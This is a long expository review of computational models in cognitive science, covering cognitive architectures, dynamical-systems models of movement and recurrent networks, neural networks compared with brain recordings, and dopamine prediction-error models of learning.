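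The researchers built this program, a memory task, and a water-jug puzzle in both ACT-R and Soar, then translated them by hand into a model checker's language. They did not run the automatic checks, so there is no success rate. They also left out the random element in ACT-R's recall and Soar's ability to learn rules. Langenfeld and colleagues had earlier used automatic checks to look for faults in ACT-R models, such as rules that leave the program stuck. These checks cannot show that a model thinks like a person, because a program can have no faults and still be a poor theory of the mind.

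### An architecture around an unexplained component

What an architecture explains depends on the language model's role in it. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the language model proposes rules for a program, but the finished program runs without it. We may not know why the model proposed a particular rule, but we can read the rule, remove it and work out what will change, just as we could with a program that a person wrote.

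*CogRec* is different because the language model takes part in decisions. An engineer can use the architecture to see why the agent queried the model, what information it sent and how it used the reply. If a recommendation is bad, the engineer can trace it to a stored rule or to a new reply from the model, and can delete the rule. But the architecture can't be used to explain why the model gave that reply, or to predict its reply for a slightly different customer.

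Chunking may also become less reliable. Soar normally finds the conditions for a new rule by tracing its own reasoning, but when a neural network does the reasoning, Soar has no record of which facts the answer depended on. A new rule that includes every fact in the question may never apply again, and one that leaves out an important fact will lead the agent to reuse the answer where it is wrong.

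Newell asked for a control structure because he wanted a theory that would limit the methods a person could be using. An agent of this kind also raises that difficulty again. A language model given a whole problem at once may solve it by any method it picked up in training, and may switch methods when the wording changes. The architecture constrains the model's behaviour more if it gives the model a narrow job, such as comparing two proposed operators. Researchers can then test how the model does that job separately, with behavioural experiments or by examining the network, and use the results to predict what the whole agent will do.

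## Minds as dynamical systems

Researchers who treat minds as dynamical systems describe a mind's state as changing continuously, whereas ACT-R and Soar describe thought as a series of separate steps. These researchers write equations for the change, much as physicists do for the motion of a planet, or estimate the equations from recordings. They explain behaviour by the paths the state can take.

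### States, attractors and bifurcations

A system's state is the set of numbers we need to work out what it will do next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and its speed. If we treat each number as a coordinate, every possible state is a point in a state space. As the pendulum swings, its state follows a path called a trajectory through that space. A network of 1,000 units has a state space with 1,000 dimensions.

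A fixed point is a state that does not change. A pendulum on a rigid rod has two, hanging straight down and balancing upright. Friction eventually brings the pendulum to rest hanging down, so that point is an attractor, a state that the system moves towards from nearby states. The upright point is unstable, because the slightest nudge sends the pendulum away from it.

A bifurcation occurs when a gradual change in conditions creates a fixed point, destroys one, or changes whether one is stable. If you stand a thin ruler on end and press down on it, it stays straight until you press hard enough, then suddenly bows to one side. The straight position is still a fixed point, but it is no longer stable.

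### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used an eighteenth-century device to argue that cognition might not be computation. To keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed when the engine's load changed, James Watt attached to it a rotating spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

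If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, l is their length and Ω is the speed of the spindle, the arms obey

θ″ = Ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ is its acceleration. The three terms stand for the outward effect of the rotation, gravity (g) and friction (r). At a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at 60 degrees when it makes 60. Below about 42 turns a minute the formula has no solution and the arms hang straight down, so the governor has a bifurcation of its own.

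Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without separate steps. Van Gelder argued that it also has no representations, mainly because the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another, and suggested that minds might work similarly.

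In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. The valve cannot respond to the speed directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form the valve could use. The governor uses the angle because it carries this information. Van Gelder had also objected that the arms lag behind the engine, so their angle rarely matches its current speed. But a representation can be out of date, and it can also help change what it represents.

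Bechtel's reply is convincing about the governor but doesn't refute the whole programme. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port had allowed that attractors and trajectories could represent things. They considered dynamical models distinctive because their rules apply to numerical quantities, whereas the rules of a computational model apply to the representations themselves.

Bechtel thinks the governor has a mechanistic explanation, because we can divide it into an engine, a set of arms and a valve linkage, each with its own job. He thinks some other dynamical models instead explain behaviour by deriving it from a general law, without identifying the parts responsible.

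### Two moving fingers

The best-known dynamical model of human movement resembles such a law. It came from experiments in which Scott Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers rhythmically, either in phase, with both fingers bending together, or in anti-phase, with one bending while the other straightened. As people sped up, the anti-phase pattern suddenly gave way to the in-phase one. The reverse never happened, and people who had switched did not switch back when they slowed down (Kelso, 2025, *The motionable mind*).

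In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described all this with one equation. Its variable is the relative phase φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers are in phase and π, or half a cycle, when they are in anti-phase. The equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are fixed points, because both sines are zero at 0 and at π. We can find out when anti-phase is stable by starting close to it:

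1. Let φ = π + ε, where ε is a small error.
2. Then sin φ is approximately −ε, and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε.
3. Substituting these gives dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε.
4. The error shrinks if 4b is greater than a, so anti-phase is stable only while b/a exceeds one quarter.

Near the in-phase pattern, the same steps give dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε. This error always shrinks, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. This stability also explains why people don't switch back when they slow down. Anti-phase becomes stable again, but the fingers are already at the in-phase attractor and nothing pushes them away from it. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

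Haken, Kelso and Bunz designed the equation to reproduce the switch, so its success in doing so is weak evidence for it. In *Movement Coordination*, Fuchs and Kelso (2009) emphasise two further predictions, that just before the switch the anti-phase pattern recovers more slowly from small errors and the relative phase varies more. If a is 1 per second, a small error halves in about 0.7 seconds when b/a is 0.5, and in about 3.5 seconds when b/a is 0.3. Random disturbances also build up more when they fade more slowly, so the relative phase would vary about 2.2 times as widely in the second case.

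Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) reported both warning signs, and Buchanan, Kelso and colleagues (1997) list several other experiments that found one or the other. There would be no reason to expect either sign if the brain simply replaced one stored movement program with another at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. The model also describes coordination between an arm and a leg, and between two people who watch each other move, so it does not depend on the details of one set of muscles.

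### Holding on to a pattern

Kelso had told his participants not to resist if they felt the pattern changing. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, compared this instruction with one to hold on. They analysed eight people, who followed a metronome that sped up from one beat a second to three. When told not to resist, five switched out of anti-phase at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second, and three never switched. Of the five who switched, three prevented the switch when told to hold on, and the other two delayed it.

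To account for this, the researchers added a term to the model, −c sin(φ − π), where c is the strength of the intention to stay in anti-phase. Anti-phase is then stable when 4b + c is greater than a. If b/a has fallen to 0.2, for example, any c above 0.2a keeps it stable. People who held the pattern at high speeds also varied more than the extra term could explain, so the researchers concluded that the effort also increased the random noise. Kelso had suggested a year earlier that a change in the noise might explain the effect without a new term. But in this model, reducing the noise could only delay the departure from an unstable pattern.

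The experiment was small, and everyone did the letting-go trials first, because in preliminary tests people who started by holding on found it very hard to stop. Practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The extra term also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers infer the strength of the intention from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the equation does not predict when someone will decide to hold on.

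### Fixed points in a trained network

With the fingers, researchers already knew which variable to study. In a recurrent neural network, whose activations feed back into later ones, they have to find the important states first. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, propose a method for this:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Define q(x) = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the rate and direction in which state x is changing. This quantity is zero only at a fixed point.
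3. Starting from many of the recorded states, adjust x to make q as small as possible. This also finds unstable fixed points, which the network would move away from if left to run.
4. Near each fixed point x*, approximate the motion by dδ/dt = F′(x*)δ, where δ is a small displacement and F′(x*) is a table of how each unit's rate of change depends on every other unit. The table shows in which directions a displacement will grow or shrink.

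They tested this on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to continuously output the sign of the latest pulse from each of three inputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three signs. Another 16 were saddles, stable in every direction but one. From a saddle, the state can move toward one memory or another, like a ball rolling down either side of a mountain pass.

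To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gave it pulses of increasing size. As the pulses grew, the state came closer to a saddle, then crossed to the other memory. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The attractors and saddles emerged from training without anyone designing them.

The method can also explain timing. A network of 200 units learned to produce waves at 51 different frequencies, depending on its input. For each input, the linear approximation around one fixed point closely predicted the frequency, even though the network's state circled that point at a distance.

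Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that they chose simple tasks. In another task, a network had to average the last two inputs, and it stored them mostly at slow points, where the state drifts very slowly. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that the researcher has to decide what counts as slow. It adds that a linear approximation around one fixed point cannot cover a region that contains another, so it cannot describe the full path from one memory to another. The paper instead fits low-dimensional curved surfaces to the network's trajectories.

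### A decision in the monkey brain

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to a real decision. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots and had to report either the main colour or the main direction of movement, depending on a cue. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, contained signals about both colour and movement, whichever one the monkey had to report. This suggests that the brain did not block the irrelevant information before it reached this area.

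The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task and examined its fixed points. For each cue, the fixed points lay roughly along a line, and the position of the network's state on that line represented the evidence so far. An input pushed the state off the line, and the state then slid back, to a point further along if the evidence was relevant and to roughly where it had started if it was irrelevant. The network could therefore receive both kinds of evidence but accumulate only the relevant kind. Its trajectories resembled those in the monkeys' brains, so the brain might ignore irrelevant evidence in the same way.

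*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) tested this conclusion by fitting two types of model directly to the recordings. In one, the inputs stayed the same and the cue changed how the prefrontal cells influenced one another, as in the trained network. In the other, those influences stayed the same and the cue slightly changed the inputs. Both types fitted the recordings about equally well and reproduced the trajectories that had seemed to favour the first explanation.

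This is another failure of identifiability, because the usual pictures summarised the activity accurately but could not show what caused it. They showed the activity along three dimensions, for colour, movement and choice, while the best models needed between 13 and 18. Even these models accounted for only about 27 per cent of the variation in the unsmoothed recordings.

Briefly disturbing the prefrontal cells might show which type of model is right. The same disturbance should fade differently depending on the cue if the cue changes how the cells influence one another, but in the same way each time if the cue changes only their inputs. Researchers could also record from the visual areas that supply those inputs to see whether their signals change as much as the input-only models require.

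### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's sense of direction shows how researchers can move from a dynamical theory to the physical parts it describes. In the 1990s, theorists who studied rats proposed that a brain could keep track of its heading with a ring attractor, a circuit that can be pictured as a ring of neurons, each standing for one direction. Neurons close together on the ring excite one another, and every active neuron inhibits the whole ring. This produces a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring. To explain how the bump moves, the theorists added two more sets of neurons, one for left turns and one for right turns. Each set receives the bump's position and passes it back shifted one step around the ring.

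In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in the fruit fly, in a part of the brain where the neurons physically form a ring. The bump moved round as the fly turned and persisted in the dark. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as expected in a circuit that allows only one bump at a time. Other researchers found neurons that shift the bump when the fly turns. Detailed maps of the fly's wiring, published from 2020, confirmed that these neurons connect back to the ring one step to the side.

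The evidence is much stronger than for the monkeys' decisions, because the theory specified connections that anatomists could look for and effects that experimenters could produce. The compass also combines the two sides of the argument about the governor. It is a dynamical system with a continuous set of attractors, and it also contains a representation, because the bump represents the fly's heading and other neurons use the bump to steer.

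### Reasoning and language

The programme's best results concern movement, memory for a few values and simple choices. Bechtel notes that other philosophers consider long-range planning a harder case, because a planner has to deal with absent things and so cannot simply respond to them the way the governor responds to the engine. Dynamical systems can store information about absent things, as the three-sign memory does, but it is difficult to explain how they combine that information.

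In that memory, three independent signs require eight attractors, and 20 would require more than a million. Listing a million attractors would explain very little about a system that can be described as 20 independent switches. Language raises the same problem, because people can understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences made of familiar words. Explaining this ability requires identifying the parts that combine and the rules for combining them, which symbolic models provide from the start.

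Trajectories can show how a network keeps track of grammar. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences. Plots of the network's state showed that it followed different paths for sentences with singular and plural subjects, which helped it predict the right verb form. But Elman used a tiny vocabulary, and the plots didn't show how the network would handle much longer sentences.

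Modern language models are harder to study this way. Researchers can plot a transformer's activations as a path, but fixed-point analysis needs a single rule that repeatedly updates a state of fixed size. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, and the amount of earlier text available to the model grows with every token. The method fits recurrent language models better because they compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state.

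## Artificial networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists also use trained networks as models of whole brain areas. They train a network on a task the brain performs too, such as recognising objects or predicting words. They then show the same pictures or sentences to the network and to a person or animal, and measure how similar their responses are. In the classic version, the network is not trained on brain recordings, so a close match suggests that learning the task is enough to produce brain-like responses.

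The method spread after 2013, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues studied the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as IT neurons did. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) describe this finding as pivotal.

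### Two measures of similarity

An encoding model predicts brain recordings from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher records one neuron and uses a network layer with two units:

1. Show both systems some training pictures. One picture gives the units activations of 1 and 0, and the neuron fires 10 times a second. Another gives 0 and 1, and the neuron fires 4 times a second.
2. Find the weights that best turn the activations into the neuron's responses. Here they are 10 and 4.
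3. Use these weights to predict the responses to new pictures. If a dog gives activations of 1 and 1, a cat 0.5 and 1, and a car 0.2 and 0.5, the predictions are 14, 9 and 4.
4. Correlate the predictions with what the neuron does. If it fires at rates of 10, 12 and 5, the correlation is 0.69.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. A neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, so researchers estimate the ceiling by comparing repeated recordings. With a ceiling of 0.9, the final score is 0.77.

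Real layers have thousands of units, so researchers also have to keep the weights from fitting noise. A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's unit activations predicts the neuron's responses well, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting weights. The researcher takes each pair of stimuli and measures how different the two response patterns are, usually as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. Doing this separately for the brain and the network gives two sets of differences:

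| Pair | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. In both, the dog and the cat are the most alike, but the pair that differs most is not the same. The ordinary correlation is 0.96, while a correlation based only on the order of the pairs is 0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a stable result, but 100 pictures would give 4,950. Because RSA compares only differences, researchers can use it to compare systems whose parts don't obviously correspond.

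### Brain-Score and the end of a trend

In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues used encoding models to create a public ranking of networks. Two macaques saw 2,560 pictures of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They saw each picture about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. The researchers used recordings from 168 neurons in IT and 88 in V4, an earlier visual area. They also measured which pictures people found hard to recognise. To calculate a network's Brain-Score, they averaged its scores for V4, IT and human behaviour, without dividing by the noise ceilings.

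The best network, DenseNet-169, had a correlation of 0.61 for IT, where the ceiling was 0.82. It therefore accounted for a little over half of the variation that any model could explain. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, had much higher Brain-Scores, but this relationship disappeared above 70 per cent accuracy. AlexNet, with 58 per cent accuracy, and PNASNet, with 83 per cent, predicted responses in IT equally well.

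The relationship has reversed with newer networks. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of them with a different set of IT recordings and found that, beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched the neurons less well. EVA-02, from 2023, outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, but it matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks recognise objects by features that people do not use. They had asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The two also agreed less for the most accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds and even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had highlighted, the match with inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved. This is better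 evidence than the trend alone, because they changed the features deliberately and the match changed as they expected.

### A model trained on mouse brains

Another way to get a good match is to train the network on brain recordings. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on recordings from mice that watched videos while running on a treadmill. The network takes in the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil width and running speed. A large shared part, the core, turns these into visual features, and a small readout combines the features to predict each neuron's activity.

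The researchers trained the core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, then froze it and fit only the smaller parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per new mouse, the typical neuron's score was above 0.65 of its ceiling. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well.

The model also predicted responses to moving patterns and flashing dots, although it had been trained only on natural videos. Researchers can therefore try an experiment on the model before running it on real neurons. Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's preferred orientation, and for the most selective neurons, the model's prediction was typically within 4 degrees of the measured value.

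The network was given no anatomical data, but a simple classifier could use a neuron's readout weights alone to identify which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Serre and Pavlick count this as partial agreement with the anatomy that still doesn't show how the circuits compute. A smaller model may be easier to learn from. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, networks with two convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns across an image, predicted most of the explainable variation in neural activity in the mouse's primary visual cortex.

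The leading models of human brain responses combine several networks. In the 2025 Algonauts contest, 263 teams tried to predict brain scans of four people watching many hours of the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The winner, Meta's TRIBE, fed the activations of separate text, sound and video networks into a transformer. Its predictions for unfamiliar kinds of film had an average correlation of 0.21 with the scans, before correction for noise. The three networks together did better than any one of them in brain areas that combine different kinds of information. A 2026 successor, TRIBE v2, extended the approach to hundreds of people.

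### Language models and a disputed result

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of language in this field, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, made while people read sentences, read short passages or listened to stories. Two sets came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Since language areas differ slightly from person to person, the researchers located them in each person with a "localiser", a short test that finds the places that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

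GPT2-XL, the best model, scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on two of the sets and 32 per cent on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, while skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. GPT2-XL scored about 51 per cent on average before any training, and they inferred that the transformer's design contributes to the match.

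A score of 100 per cent was less impressive than it sounds, because the ceilings were low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

A more serious problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues had put sentences from the same passage into both the training and the test data. Brain signals drift slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A model that has learned the responses to the third and fifth sentences of a passage can therefore estimate the response to the fourth from its position alone.

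In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered. One of them, Idan Blank, had also worked on the original study. They built a model that contained only information about which items were close together in time, and no language. With the original way of splitting the data, it matched the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When they held out whole passages or stories instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

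When Hadidi and colleagues used the better split and excluded two simple models that give each word the same representation in every context, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer matched the brain data better. Each item's position in the text and its number of words accounted for more than 98 per cent of what the untrained GPT2-XL could explain. Together with context-free word representations for the passages, they accounted for over 80 per cent of what the trained version could explain.

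This removes most of the support for the original conclusions from these three data sets. The brain may still be responding to more than position, because a sentence's meaning also builds up from word to word. The original conclusions may also hold for other recordings. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other data, and only one had the same fault. Several large studies of people listening to long stories did find that better predictors matched the brain better.

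Even when a language model's activity matches the brain's, prediction may not be the reason. If the brain's responses mainly reflected its guesses about the next word, a model's last layers should match them best, since those layers produce the model's guess. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* points out that the middle layers usually match best. Learning to predict words may instead produce features that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may have similar features for other reasons.

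### The case against benchmarks

Jeffrey Bowers, who also criticised Centaur and Bayesian models, has argued that a model's high score is weak evidence of how a brain works, even when the statistics are sound. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) uses the analogy of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in a completely different way.

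The dog, cat and car show how this could happen with vision. The dog and the cat have similar shapes, but both are also furry. A network that ignored shape and responded only to texture would still represent them as the most alike, so its differences among the three could match those of a brain that relies on shape. This is a real risk. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, standard networks tended to label them "elephant" where people labelled them "cat".

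Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments, in which they change one property of the pictures and compare the results. Brain-Score includes data from one such experiment, which compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. But Brain-Score averages over all the conditions, so the final score cannot show whether the change affected a network in the same way it affected people. Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision.

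That conclusion is probably too broad. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports such an experiment, in which changing the strength of the visual signal affected people and networks in the same way. But according to the paper, the similarity may come from the stimulus itself rather than from a shared mechanism.

Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, propose a checklist of ten basic facts about early vision, which they say the Brain-Score benchmark lacks. One of these facts is that a striped pattern is harder to see against a background with stripes at a similar angle. They tested three models, and the one whose stages they had designed to follow the visual pathway was the most human-like. A network trained to divide pictures into regions did worst. Some of the most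 human-like model's success was guaranteed, because its designers had built in how its units respond to small patches of a picture.

In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) accept that networks often miss constraints that psychologists have discovered. They would keep the networks and change the tasks, so that models have to understand scenes and prepare actions as animals do. This is compatible with the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues recommend, since researchers could run them on those networks too.

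### Separating models and driving neurons

On ordinary pictures, most good models give the same answers, so very different models can score equally well. Tal Golan and colleagues therefore designed "controversial stimuli", on which models disagree. They adjusted an image until one handwritten-digit network confidently classified it as a 3, for example, and another as a 7, so people's answers could match at most one of them. In their 2020 study, the model whose answers were closest to people's recognised a digit by calculating how well it could generate the image, though no model fully matched human judgements. In 2023 they compared nine language models using pairs of sentences, and GPT-2's choices of the more natural sentence best matched people's.

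Researchers can also test a model by using it to control brain activity. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design pictures that should make chosen sites in a monkey's visual area V4 fire as strongly as possible. At a typical site, the designed pictures raised the firing rate about 39 per cent above the highest rate that natural pictures had produced.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to five people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences. They then searched a large collection for sentences that the model predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses. In new participants, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised activity in the language areas by about 86 per cent compared with ordinary sentences, while those chosen for weak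 responses almost eliminated it. Simple sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced little activity, and surprising ones produced more.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that the models only fit existing data, because the researchers chose extreme stimuli in advance and then recorded new responses to them. They do not fully resolve the problem raised by the clock example. Someone can use a digital clock to predict when a mechanical one will strike twelve, but not what will happen if a gear is removed. Bashivan and Tuckute's teams changed only the stimuli, so they tested how well the models predict the brain's responses without testing whether the models describe the mechanism that produces them.

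### What a good match explains

If a network matches the brain without being trained on brain data, its training goal and design are sufficient to produce responses of that kind. Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify objects matched neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. They could therefore argue that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual system, an explanation at Marr's computational level.

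Even if training on a particular goal is enough to make a network resemble the brain, the brain may not share that goal. Linsley and colleagues note that networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of pictures, also match the visual cortex well. Centaur predicted human brain scans better after training on people's choices, which is a different goal again. To find out which goal matters, researchers need to change the goal while keeping the design and the data the same, but most comparisons use ready-made networks that differ in all three.

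Comparisons of network designs have the same weakness. The visual cortex has many recurrent connections, and recurrent networks tend to match its activity better than networks without such connections. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested whether recurrent networks also behave more like people when objects are partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. The relationship between recurrence and human-like behavior was complicated, because network size also mattered.

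None of these matches between artificial networks and the brain yet explains how the brain produces its responses. Van Bree distinguishes an account of how a system could possibly work from one of how it actually works. A network offers the first kind. To reach the second, researchers would have to show that particular neurons carry out the same steps as the network, which requires anatomy and interventions on the brain. Models of fly vision built from wiring diagrams start with the anatomy.

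Researchers can at least study the network's parts separately. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* used the outputs of individual attention heads to predict brain activity. These outputs predicted it about as well as the model's full word representations did, so researchers can investigate which ways of combining words account for a match between the model and the brain.

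### Looking for language areas in language models

Researchers can also turn the comparison round and use neuroscientists' methods on networks. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) place encoding models at Marr's algorithmic level and the search for specialised parts at the level of implementation, for networks as well as for brains. In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localiser to 18 language models:

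1. Give the model the kind of sentences and strings of made-up words that people read in the scanner.
2. Record the activation of each unit.
3. Select the small fraction of units, 1 per cent or less, that respond most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model's language.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of randomly chosen units.

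Removing the selected units severely damaged the models' performance on tests of grammar and other language skills, while removing random units had little effect. The selected units also matched recordings from human language areas better than random units did. The researchers also used localisers for demanding reasoning and for thinking about people's beliefs, and found specialised units in some models but not in others.

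The result shows that a contrast developed for brains can find units that a language model depends on. It is weaker evidence that those units form a separate language system, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be important for everything the model does. Random units are also an easy comparison, since many of them may be nearly inactive. A stricter control would remove units that are just as active but respond equally to sentences and made-up words.

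Some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, which is part of the evidence that the human language system is separate from reasoning. The equivalent test is difficult to run on a language model because the problems usually reach it as text. If the model fails them after losing its language units, it may be unable to reason or just unable to read the question.

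## Models of how the brain learns and what motivates it

A network that matches the brain's responses models what a brain can do once it has learned. Other researchers study how the brain learns and what drives it, rather than what it has learned. They hope to describe its learning rules and drives in a few pages, as an engineer can describe a language model's training without understanding the billions of weights it produces.

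### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release across wide areas. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that short bursts of activity in these neurons signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They took their formula from temporal-difference learning, a method by which computer programs learn to predict rewards:

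δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the predicted total reward from then until the end of the trial, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then changes each prediction by a fraction α of its error. The rule for updating Q in simpler learning models uses only the reward and the current prediction, whereas this one also uses the next prediction.

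Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows after a short wait. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all predictions start at zero. On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1. This raises the prediction just before the juice to 0.5. On the second trial the juice is half expected, and the prediction at the start of the wait also starts to rise, because a higher prediction now follows it.

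| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error during the wait | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Recordings from monkeys followed the same pattern. A monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its usual level at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing else happened then, so the drop must reflect an expectation about timing.

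The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning, but rats given a drug that blocks their dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. The model's treatment of time is weaker. It gives each moment after the light its own adjustable weight, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain might do this.

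### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that the dopamine signal only sometimes resembles a prediction error. In their account, an animal that gets a reward looks back for its cause. Suppose a light came on shortly before 90 per cent of rewards but only 20 per cent of random moments. In simplified form, the strength of the association is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The animal can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a reward is after the light.

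Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards, which weaken the link between a cue and its usual reward. Some extra rewards came without warning, while others followed a different cue. Both kinds reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so the backward-looking account seems to predict the same effect for both. But the unannounced rewards weakened the link more. This fits prediction-error models, in which unannounced rewards raise what the animal expects between trials, so the original cue adds less to that expectation. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as similar. If so, when every reward follows one of the cues, the general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the original cue's link to its reward.

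Another test is the order in which the signals appear. If we left out the juice on the third trial in the table, the error would already be −0.75, although the light's error is only 0.25. Standard prediction-error models therefore predict that the dip for a missing reward develops at least as early as the response to the cue. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, however, the response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials without a reward, and the dip only after about 107. A model in which animals learn the timing of a reward later could explain this, but it would have to drop the gradual backward movement in the table.

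Dopamine also sometimes rises steadily as a reward approaches. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, this rise depends on the time between trials, and a prediction-error model can reproduce that dependence only if its discount factor, γ, changes with the time between trials. The paper finds no clear reason why γ should change.

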